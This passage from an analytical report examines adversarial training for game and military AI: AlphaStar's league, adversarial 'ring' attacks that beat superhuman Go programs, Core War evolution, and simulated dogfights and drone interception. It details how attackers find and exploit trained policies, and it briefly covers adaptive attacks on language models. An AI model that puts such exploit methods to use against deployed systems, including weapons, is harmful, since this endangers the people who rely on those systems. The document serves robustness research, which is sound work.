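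Exploiters improved AlphaStar further. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, using each league's equilibrium mixture of players, to measure how exploitable it was as a group. The score rose from 6 percent with main agents alone to 35 percent with main exploiters and 62 percent with both kinds of exploiter.

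The human games mattered at least as much. Without any human data, the rating fell to 149, compared with 936 for the imitator that had never trained against other agents. Training against past opponents therefore worked in combination with a large library of human strategies, which a force facing a new kind of drone does not have.

### Did the league stop cycling?

Vinyals and colleagues ran a cross-version test in the form of a round-robin tournament among all the players from the 44 days of training. They used the results to calculate the equilibrium among the players that existed at each point. Most of the weight in the equilibrium fell on recent players. For example, one player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players completely dominated that player. If strategies had been cycling, old players would have kept a large share of the equilibrium,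 because some of them would still have beaten the newest ones.

They also counted cycles directly across the whole league. A cycle is a trio in which the first player beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in at least 70 percent of games. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents.

Part of that gap comes from the number of players. Under the storage rules, the league kept at least two and a half times as many copies of exploiters as of main agents, so there were at least 40 times as many trios with an exploiter as without. But there were 15,000 times as many cycles with an exploiter as without. The league therefore did not remove cycles from StarCraft. The exploiters continued to cycle among themselves, while the main agents trained against them and mostly improved.

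Two other results support the same conclusion, though less directly. The main agents improved over time against a separate set of agents that followed 17 chosen strategies, and the main exploiters did worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues took both results as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

Another possible explanation for the exploiters' decline is that they became worse at finding weaknesses. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and found that its exploiters gradually lost this ability. They suggest that an unguided search of all possible strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. If the same thing happened in the original league, the exploiters' poor results are weaker evidence of the main agents' robustness than they seem. The tournament evidence is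 less affected because it compares main agents with one another.

AlphaStar's matches against people showed that it was strong, but they tested its robustness much less. It reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, with all three races and outranked 99.8 percent of ranked players. It played from anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues say these matches do not directly measure how easily people could exploit the program under repeated play. They ended one stage of testing early after the accounts were no longer anonymous.

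There are signs that AlphaStar would have done worse in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, told Google DeepMind that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues point to published games in which Grandmasters easily beat it with a "cannon rush", an early attack using gun towers built close to the enemy's base. The 17 strategies in the separate test had included a cannon rush, so better results on that test evidently did not protect AlphaStar from people who used the same idea in their own way.

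### Smaller and later leagues

A smaller version of AlphaStar's league failed in a different way. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt the league at the Chinese company Tencent for a single race, generating games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. Their main agent kept improving, but in several repeat runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks. The other agents in the league also used few types of unit.

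An attack can remain dominant simply because no player in the league has learned to counter it. This is not cycling, and from games within the league alone, it could look as if the strategies had settled. The equilibrium test that AlphaStar passed would not reveal the problem, since it considers only players the league has produced.

Han and colleagues thought the league had explored too little. An exploiter that restarts from the imitator has to catch up with a main agent that never restarts. AlphaStar's exploiters could do that in about a day. At Tencent's scale, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days, and exploiters with less training could hardly keep up.

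They responded by building in variety from the start. They trained six specialist imitators, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used these as starting points for some exploiters. They also let exploiters restart from an earlier exploiter that still won 20 to 50 percent of its games against the main agent, instead of starting over. In a one-week comparison, these changes made the main agents clearly more robust than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league.

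The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 players. The main agent won more than half its games against every stored player except a few of the newest exploiters. Its versions from the last days of training won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. Variety does not fully explain these results, because the developers had by then added some hand-written rules and a penalty for moving too far from the agent's previous version.

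Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, directed the exploiters' search. In half of the restarts, they assigned an exploiter an opening that the main agent had barely learned to carry out. In another 30 percent, the exploiter started from the current main agent and refined one of its most successful openings, to look for weaknesses in how the main agent handled the details. In the rest, exploiters searched freely, as in AlphaStar. The agents also learned to predict what the opponent was building and earned a reward for useful scouting.

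Huang and colleagues trained the new main agent and the one from their AlphaStar copy for ten days on the same hardware, then tested both against every player in both leagues. The copy's main agent won 70 percent of its games on average, but against one opponent it won only 1 percent, losing almost every game. The new main agent won 84 percent on average and 44 percent against the opponent it did worst against. The original AlphaStar trained for longer and with far more computing power, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to it.

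They also had three professional players each play 20 games against a fixed version of the new agent, in two sessions a week apart, a kind of test that AlphaStar's online matches had not included. The professionals could watch replays between games, and the team encouraged them to try different methods to find weaknesses. Two chose to be paid by results, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

The agent led all three players at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned more about it. It finished with 10 wins and 10 losses against two of them and 12 wins and 8 losses against the third. Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a strategy that beat it consistently.

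The trend is less reassuring than the totals, because the agent started ahead and finished level, so it must have lost more games than it won after taking the lead. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued. But the test resembles the period between two military updates, when one side's software stays fixed and people on the other side study it.

Results from another game suggest that a single exploiter can beat many of the agents a league has trained. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied league training to a fighting game and compared stored players at one stage of the run. One main exploiter had a high probability of beating each past version of the main agent it faced. Researchers have also found similar attacks against strong Go programs.

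### Varying the length of memory in Core War

StarCraft leagues take too much computation to run many times, so they offer little evidence on how many past opponents a system needs to train against. Core War takes much less computation. In this programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors run in the same computer memory, and each wins by making the others crash. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

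In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors in 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the model writes new programs and edits promising ones, and the system keeps the best program of each behavioural type. The round's champion is the program that does best against the starting warrior. In later rounds, new programs fight the champions of the last *K* rounds. Kumar and colleagues tried several values of *K*. With *K* = 1, each champion only has to beat the one before it.

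Lengthening the memory from *K* = 1 to *K* = 10 cut the total number of three-way cycles among the champions by 77 percent. This count is not comparable with AlphaStar's, because in the Core War experiment even a slightly better score in a one-on-one battle counted as a win. Some of the remaining cycles may reflect near-ties.

Kumar and colleagues also tested each champion against 317 human-written warriors and measured its generality, the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of *K*, including *K* = 1. Champions can therefore cycle and still improve overall, as in the games that Balduzzi and colleagues split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

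The programs had never faced most of the human warriors in this test, so they had not improved only by learning to beat the archive, as Simione and Nolfi's earlier robots had. In Core War, training against a changing set of opponents seems to have produced broader skill than training against a single fixed opponent. In a separate experiment, warriors that evolved to beat one particular human program could beat or tie with only about 28 percent of human warriors on average.

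The champions also behaved more alike across the 96 runs. Kumar and colleagues measured this by comparing the champions' scores against all the human warriors. The champions' code did not converge, so different programs were arriving at similar ways of fighting. The effect was weak and appeared only when many runs were analysed together.

Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. The fitted curves follow the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the first ten rounds bring as much change as the next 90, or the 900 after that. Full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. This looks most like the second of the three courses, in which progress slows down.

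Part of the slowdown comes from the training method. Each new program has to fight all earlier champions, so the newest champion makes up half of the opposition in round two but only a tenth in round ten, and successive rounds become more alike. The old champions also never change, whereas a real enemy would update its systems, and its newest one would matter far more than a tenth. The method less easily explains the similarity between separate runs, which Kumar and colleagues had not expected.

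### Every player has the same owner

Training against past opponents reduced cycling in both games. However, one operator owned all the players in each game and could replay any of them, which rival armed forces cannot do. AlphaStar's developers ran about 192,000 games at once.

An owner can also use information from both sides of the game during training. The part of AlphaStar that estimated its chance of winning had access to the opponent's observations during training, although the program did not have this information in real matches. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained with this information won 82 percent of their games against fixed opponents on average, compared with 22 percent for agents trained without it.

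In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) rewarded an exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent rated as bad for itself. These exploiters learned faster than ordinary ones in games ranging from tic-tac-toe to *For Honor*, a commercial combat game. The method needs the main agent's internal estimates, which an enemy would keep secret.

Every weakness that an exploiter finds in a league becomes training material for the main agent, but an enemy that finds a weakness has good reason to wait for an important moment to use it. Even systems with several separate learners usually rely on cooperation. In *DEI* (2026), a successor to the Core War experiment, different language models evolve warriors on separate computers, but each computer sends its champions to the others.

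An armed force could still run its own league, with imitations of the enemy's systems and exploiters trained against the force's current system. But its rival could do the same, and none of these experiments involved two separately owned leagues retraining against each other.

The closest case is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two leagues that trained separately and then met. By the later stages of training, the exploiters in their AlphaStar copy had become much less effective against its main agent, so the opponent that this agent beat in only 1 percent of games probably came from the other league. If so, the main agent looked increasingly safe to its own developers while a rival already had a player that beat it almost every time.

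## Experiments in Go: repeated attack and repair

KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, apparently without exploiting any serious weakness. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the new program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

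These results form a loop: KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such loops become rare near the highest level of play in games like Go. But they had sampled programs of varying strength, and such a sample is unlikely to include one trained only to beat KataGo.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

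The attacker starts by placing a small group where KataGo can surround it. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the empty points beside it and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside first, as an amateur would, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

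Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because the stones form a ring. The name has nothing to do with cycles of strategies.

To choose its moves, KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines before each move.

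Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's weights.

Wang and colleagues first found a different weakness. Their attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it learned the ring attack.

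The 97 percent figure is for KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90 percent of games.

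### Training on known attacks, and a new kind of network

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that showed the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won again, taking 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was this same training on known attacks, which had run for a year by December 2023. Two new attackers beat that version of KataGo. One used rings again, and the other got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which let the attacker revive a group that had been effectively captured.

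KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent and the gift attacker's from 91 percent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The retrained attacker learned to build larger rings and won 75 percent of games against the May version.

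Another defence was to use a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which processes it in small neighbourhoods. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account by the research institute FAR.AI, explains that the team therefore expected the transformer to cope better with patterns as large as a ring.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that won two of three games against professionals. A ring attacker adapted to this transformer won 78 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

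The transformer made the same kind of mistake on a much smaller board. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White an average 79.9 percent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that punishes this mistake. They also cite a 2024 network combining both designs, which was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

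### Nine rounds of retraining

The remaining defence comes closest to mutual retraining. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each round, they trained the defender first. It played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When the defender's win rate levelled off, they trained the attacker against the new defender until the attacker won most games at a chosen search level or reached its training limit.

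After nine rounds, the researchers matched every attacker against every defender, in effect a cross-version test. With at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers also did well against defenders from earlier rounds. Both sides made what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress, rather than cycling through old strategies.

The defenders' training data still included games from every earlier round, which helps to explain their record. The attackers' data did not include the earliest rounds, yet their newer attacks still worked on older defenders.

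All nine attackers used rings, which grew in the second round, shrank in the third, grew in the fifth and shrank slightly in the ninth. Someone who saw only these shapes might have wrongly concluded that the attacker was going back to old ideas.

Results from a single round could also mislead. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so a developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have thought the defence had worked. But the ninth attacker beat all the defenders, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had probably got stuck during training.

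The ninth attacker, which the final defender had never trained against, won 59 percent of their games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, the highest setting tested for that pair. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker, starting from an early version that did not yet use rings. Without access to any of the earlier defenders, it found its own form of ring attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

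The defender had therefore improved against past opponents but was still vulnerable to new ones. A human would hardly notice the difference between the old and new attacks, since anyone who can stop one ring attack can almost certainly stop them all.

The table shows how the main attackers did. Compute is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
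|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger-ring attacker | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
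| Final defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attacker | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short and the attacker's total includes training the original ring attacker. Adapting that attacker took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

### What attack and repair cost

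Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender took 8 GPU-days and the attacker 1,195. Repairing the defender against a known attack therefore took relatively little compute. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's project page, describes this as the one positive sign in the results.

The factor of 18 and the 26 percent in the table compare different things. The factor of 18 covers only the nine rounds. The 26 percent compares all the compute used for the ninth attacker, 7,337 GPU-days, with all the compute used for the final defender, 28,296 GPU-days. Most of the defender's total is the 21,681 GPU-days that went into the original KataGo, and it also includes the earlier attackers the defender trained against. An attack can take far more compute than the repair that follows it and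 still take much less than building the system.

Tseng and colleagues read their results as suggesting that attackers have the advantage, since their method always found a successful attack. That seems right for a defender that has to be safe before its first match. It has to search for attacks itself, which takes more compute than repairing them, and it may miss the one that the enemy finds. A defender that can tolerate losing a few games is better off, because the enemy does the searching and each loss supplies training data for a repair that takes little compute.

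The nine rounds made the defender harder to beat at high search levels, where the fresh attacker's win rate stalled at 4 percent, but helped little at low levels. After 500 GPU-days, the fresh attacker was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

The defence also somewhat reduced the program's general skill. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66 percent of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from, although it was still far better than any human.

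A defender also can't safely take an attacker's lack of progress as evidence that the defense is strong. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the fresh attacker would have done the same with more training.

### Why more search stops some attacks

More search during play weakened every attack, but some much more than others. When the final defender's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker's win rate dropped from 81 to 4 percent. The ninth attacker still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

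Part of the explanation is how soon a mistake leads to a loss. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away the stones only a few moves before the damage appears, so a somewhat deeper search finds the problem. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the attacker can delay the capture beyond the range of the search. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fresh attacker also used rings and still failed against deeper search.

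The ninth attacker and the fresh attacker both trained against defenders using at most 512 visits, but only the ninth attacker's method carried over to much higher visit counts, so this limit does not explain the difference. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the amount of training or the starting point may matter.

Search by the defender also increases the compute an attacker needs. When the defender's search rose from 256 to 1,024 visits, the fresh attacker needed slightly more than four times as much compute to learn to win, mainly because each training game required more. This protection is useful where the defender has time to search, but an interceptor closing on a drone has very little.

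### Agents trained in a league

KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, so training against varied opponents might have prevented these failures. Both Go teams suggested trying such methods, including AlphaStar's league.

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on the video game Street Fighter II. The researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new agent to beat it until the new agent stopped improving. They defined exploitability as the new agent's final win rate and measured it separately for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen.

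| Training method | Exploitability, left / right |
|---|---|
| League | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning independently | 96% / 91% |
| Only the game's built-in opponent | 99% / 99% |

The league produced the highest-rated agent on the left side and PSRO the highest-rated on the right, but neither agent was much less exploitable than those trained by simpler methods. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

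The results show that a league can improve an agent's rating while leaving it almost as easy to exploit. They do not show how AlphaStar itself would have fared against an exploiter with unlimited practice, because these agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The agents had no human games to learn from, and the game's built-in opponent had a higher rating than most of them.

### Newer work

The KataGo project was still releasing stronger networks in April 2026. It rates them through matches among a variety of KataGo networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these ratings do not measure exploitability.

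Finding attacks faster would help developers most, since that was the slow part of the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a trained agent fails, without training an attacker first. Its quality-diversity search collects many different failures instead of refining one. A rival could also use a faster search, so it would not clearly favour defenders.

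Other researchers are extending adversarial training to settings that are not zero-sum. When two agents share a goal, an attacker can ruin the result just by refusing to cooperate, which teaches its partner nothing. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) avoid this by requiring the attacker's behaviour to be a best response to at least one partner it might meet. They report that the resulting agents cope better with unfamiliar partners. For armed forces, this is more relevant to teams of friendly drones than to fights with an enemy.

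Defenses for language models have had similar partial success. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a model against an attacking model cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 45 to 7 percent, but another such attack still worked a quarter of the time.

### What carries over to weapons

None of these experiments involved weapons, so any lesson for armed forces is an inference. The military equivalent of a ring attack might be an odd manoeuvre that a competent pilot would never fly but that makes a particular interceptor miss.

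The biggest difference is that the attackers in Go could run a frozen copy of the defender as often as they liked. An enemy would have to capture or steal a weapon's software to get a working copy, or try to build an imitation from long observation. Encrypting the software, as Ukraine does on its drones, makes a working copy harder to get.

Attacks can work without such access, though usually less well. Wang and colleagues' original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues' ninth attacker did better against a closer relative of its target. It won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never trained against. The gift attacker won no games against the original KataGo or the transformer.

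People transferred the ring attack to other Go programs much more successfully than programs did. Once they understood the idea, they used it to beat several of them, including FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Access to KataGo mattered for discovering the weakness but not for exploiting it elsewhere. An enemy might likewise find a flaw in a freely available model and try to exploit it in weapons that use similar software. Forces that build on the same public models could share the same weaknesses.

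The frozen copy is a more realistic feature, because a fielded version usually stays fixed between updates. Frequent updates shorten the time an enemy has to study each version but do not automatically remove its weaknesses. The retrained ring attacker from 2023 kept beating successive KataGo networks of the same design until the developer added positions from that attack to the training data. A force that retrains every month on ordinary flight data could keep the same weakness all year.

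Owners have the advantage of perfect access to their own systems, so they can run the same kind of search before an enemy does. But what they find depends heavily on where the search starts. In Go, different starting points led to the gift attack and several distinct forms of the ring attack. A force could therefore repair every weakness its own testers found and still miss the enemy's method.

Some other differences between Go and drone combat favor the defender, while others favor the attacker. An attacker in Go can place a stone on any legal point and lose thousands of practice games with little consequence, but a drone has to obey physics, and a simulation that gets the physics wrong may produce attacks that fail in the air. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend, with superhuman programs, fixed rules and few possible moves, whereas a drone's camera has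 to handle a far wider range of inputs.

A human supervisor could stop many such failures, since amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. But the supervisor needs enough time to notice the problem and take over, which a fast interception may not allow. Fielding several different networks at once is another possible safeguard. It would have limited the damage from the gift attack, which worked on few networks, but it would have helped much less against the ring attack, which worked in some form on every design the researchers tried.

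## Military simulations: air combat, drone interception, wargames and crisis games

Simulated air combat is closer to real weapons than Go is, because the aircraft follow approximately realistic physics. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme later installed such agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 the X-62A, with safety pilots aboard, flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

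*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the runner-up in the trials had also beaten a human expert. The runner-up's developers had trained several networks to fly in different styles and another network to choose among them. These wins show that the agents were strong but, like AlphaStar's online matches, they don't show how the agents would do against an opponent with time to study them.

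### Dogfights between successive generations

Chai and colleagues trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 and recorded how each generation did against the earlier ones. An aircraft wins by catching the enemy inside a cone that reaches 3 km ahead of its nose. One network picks the roll and pitch angles, and a second moves the control surfaces to reach them. The first generation learned without self-play. Each later generation trained against opponents drawn with equal probability from all the earlier ones, until its results stopped improving. The table gives each generation's win rate over 64 fights per pairing.

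| | Against an aircraft flying straight | Against generation 1 | Against generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 86% | | |
| Generation 2 | 95% | 88% | |
| Generation 3 | 94% | 78% | 84% |

This small cross-version test shows progress. With three generations, a cycle could have appeared only if the first had beaten the third, which did not happen. The third generation did somewhat worse against the first than the second did. Chai and colleagues attribute this to training against a mixture of opponents, which can slightly reduce an agent's wins against any one of them. With 64 fights per pairing, the difference could also be due to chance.

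They then replaced the third-generation strategy's trained flight controller with a conventional one. Its win rate fell from 78 to 50 percent against the first generation and from 84 to 31 percent against the second. The tactics were the same, but the aircraft now turned more slowly. A ranking of combat policies may therefore hold only for the aircraft and flight controller used to test them, and a redesign could erase the gains from several rounds of retraining.

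*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) used a relatively simple simulator that added errors to the enemy's apparent position, as a real sensor would. The researchers trained one agent by plain self-play, replacing its opponent with a fresh copy of the agent every 50,000 time steps, and another without self-play. In 1,000 fights, the self-play agent won 726, lost 99 and tied 175. When the training opponent moved at random 90 percent of the time, the resulting agent won only 574 and lost 309, so the quality of the practice opponent mattered.

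Tasbas and colleagues did not match successive versions against each other, so their results do not show whether strategies cycled. Neither team trained a new agent to beat its best one, which is how Li and colleagues measured exploitability in Street Fighter.

### A pursuit in which the current score misled

The clearest sign of forgetting in simulated flight comes from a chase between two small drones. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a pursuer to get close to an evader and keep it in view, and trained the evader to break away. They measured the share of time the evader was in view, so a higher figure is better for the pursuer.

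In two runs of plain self-play, the pursuer kept the current evader in view 16 percent of the time at the start and 91 and 79 percent at the end. But the final pursuers kept an evader saved after 10,000 updates in view only 54 and 43 percent of the time, compared with 73 and 71 percent for the pursuers from update 10,000.

The evaders also got worse. A fixed, hand-written pursuer had them in view about 4 percent of the time early in training and 12 percent at the end, which was higher than when training began. So part of the rise in the current score came from evaders becoming easier to follow. Both sides got worse against fixed opponents, which shows that the agents forgot some of what they had learned. A full cycle would also require them to return to their old strategies, and these results don't show that.

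Tang and colleagues compared plain self-play with two methods that train against stored opponents, one choosing them equally often and the other favouring those the agent fails against. All three methods had the same amount of training, and plain self-play had the highest average score in both roles against trained opponents from across the study. Each method was run only twice, so the ranking is tentative.

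Tang and colleagues also flew a trained pair on real quadrotors, each running its own policy on board. The policies had no further training after simulation. Neither drone crashed in ten trials, and the pursuer kept the evader in view 64 percent of the time on average. The conditions were easy, however, because the indoor arena had no obstacles and cameras on the walls tracked both drones and supplied their positions.

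### Three drones with nets

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, July 2026) found a large benefit from stored opponents. Gavin and Bronz trained three drones with nets slung beneath them to catch a fourth, equally agile drone within ten seconds. Gavin works partly for the French defence company Thales.

The pursuers and the evader trained in turns. While the pursuers trained, the evader's policies stayed frozen. The pursuers played half their episodes against the evader's latest version and half against stored versions, with harder ones chosen more often according to the same weighting formula as AlphaStar's league. Once the pursuers did well enough against all the stored versions, the system saved a copy of them and the evader began to train. Each side trained for 5 billion time steps, and the whole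 process took about five and a half hours on one desktop computer.

Gavin and Bronz then ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing of pursuers and evader. The table shows how often some of the pursuers made a catch.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader from plain self-play | Evader trained against stored opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional guidance with collision avoidance | 72% | 65% | 20% |
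| Trained only against the scripted evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| Plain self-play | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Trained against stored opponents | 88% | 93% | 88% |

The pursuers in the last row won by a wide margin. Their 88 percent capture rate against the strongest evader slightly overstates their advantage, because they had trained against versions of that evader and the other pursuers had not. But they also caught the plain self-play evader 93 percent of the time, though they had never trained against it.

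Stored opponents helped a lot here but not in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Gavin and Bronz kept half the practice for the newest opponent, whereas Tang and colleagues' two methods used only saved versions. In StarCraft, too, training only against past versions had made an agent weaker, and a half-and-half mixture had worked best. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

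Gavin and Bronz compared training methods rather than successive versions, so they did not look for cycles. They also did not train a new evader against the finished pursuers or run flight tests. The simulated drones knew each other's exact positions and velocities, which a real interceptor has to estimate from a camera or radar.

### Wargames with unequal sides

In a computer wargame, a red and a blue side move units such as tanks and infantry across a map, and the rules determine which units see and hit each other. China's best-known program for playing these games is AlphaWar, from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023), a review from the same institute by Yin, Zhao and colleagues, describes AlphaWar as combining learning from examples with self-play. This combination kept AlphaWar's strategies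 varied, which Yin and colleagues think partly eased the problem of strategies that beat one another in a cycle.

AlphaWar's developers say it passed a Turing test in 2020, meaning that experienced players could not tell it from a human. Chen adds in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it trailed the top human players in coordinating units and using weapons. A program can play like a person without being hard to beat, and one that imitates people may well share weaknesses that people already know how to exploit.

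Most of the other programs in China's wargame contests didn't learn. According to Yin and colleagues, dozens of teams, and sometimes more than a hundred, have entered each year since 2017, and most wrote down the tactics of good human players as rules. It is easy to see why such programs act as they do, but they adapt poorly to new scenarios and can't play better than the people they copy.

In their review, Yin and colleagues argue that methods from StarCraft may not carry over to wargames, because wargame scenarios lack the balance that StarCraft's designers gave its three races. In a typical scenario, red has the weaker force and better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. Self-play methods usually train both sides in the same way, and the review's authors warn that the weaker side may then never learn to fight properly. They also doubt that the weaker side should aim for a Nash equilibrium.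 An equilibrium strategy limits its losses, but a side that is likely to lose anyway may do better by exploiting the opponent's particular mistakes, even if this exposes it to a counter-attack.

Chance is another difficulty. The result of every attack depends in large part on dice, so the same shot may destroy a unit or do nothing, and a destroyed unit never comes back. A good decision can therefore lose the game, which makes it hard for a program to learn which decisions were good. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved either problem when they wrote the review. The learning programs they cite from other teams had fought in cut-down scenarios, such as two tanks a side.

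The usual ratings of playing strength also fail when strategies beat one another in a cycle. A more elaborate rating can account for cycles, but Yin and colleagues note that it still depends on the order of the matches and on which programs are used as benchmarks. They add that nobody has proved that self-play of the kind used for StarCraft approaches an equilibrium in games this complex.

Chinese officers are also experimenting with AI at a higher level of command. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang that has full authority over all branches of the force in large computer wargames. Its developers modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws. They confine it to the laboratory because Chinese rules forbid an AI to lead the armed forces.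 The published description gives no win rates or comparison of versions, so it offers no evidence on whether the commander's strategies stabilise.

### A stable answer to the wrong enemy

In all these experiments, training prepares a policy only for what the simulated opponent can do. This weakness matters more for armed forces than for game players, because both sides in StarCraft training have the same capabilities they would have in a real match, while an armed force has to build its simulated enemy from assumptions.

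In this example, the defender must again station interceptors low or high, but each interceptor now has some chance of stopping any drone. The defender's simulator includes attackers that fly low and attackers that fly high, but the real enemy has also learned to fly in low and climb at the last moment. The table shows the percentage of drones stopped, using invented numbers.

| | Low | High | Low, then a late climb (missing from the simulator) |
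|---|---|---|---|
| Guard low | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Guard high | 30 | 70 | 50 |

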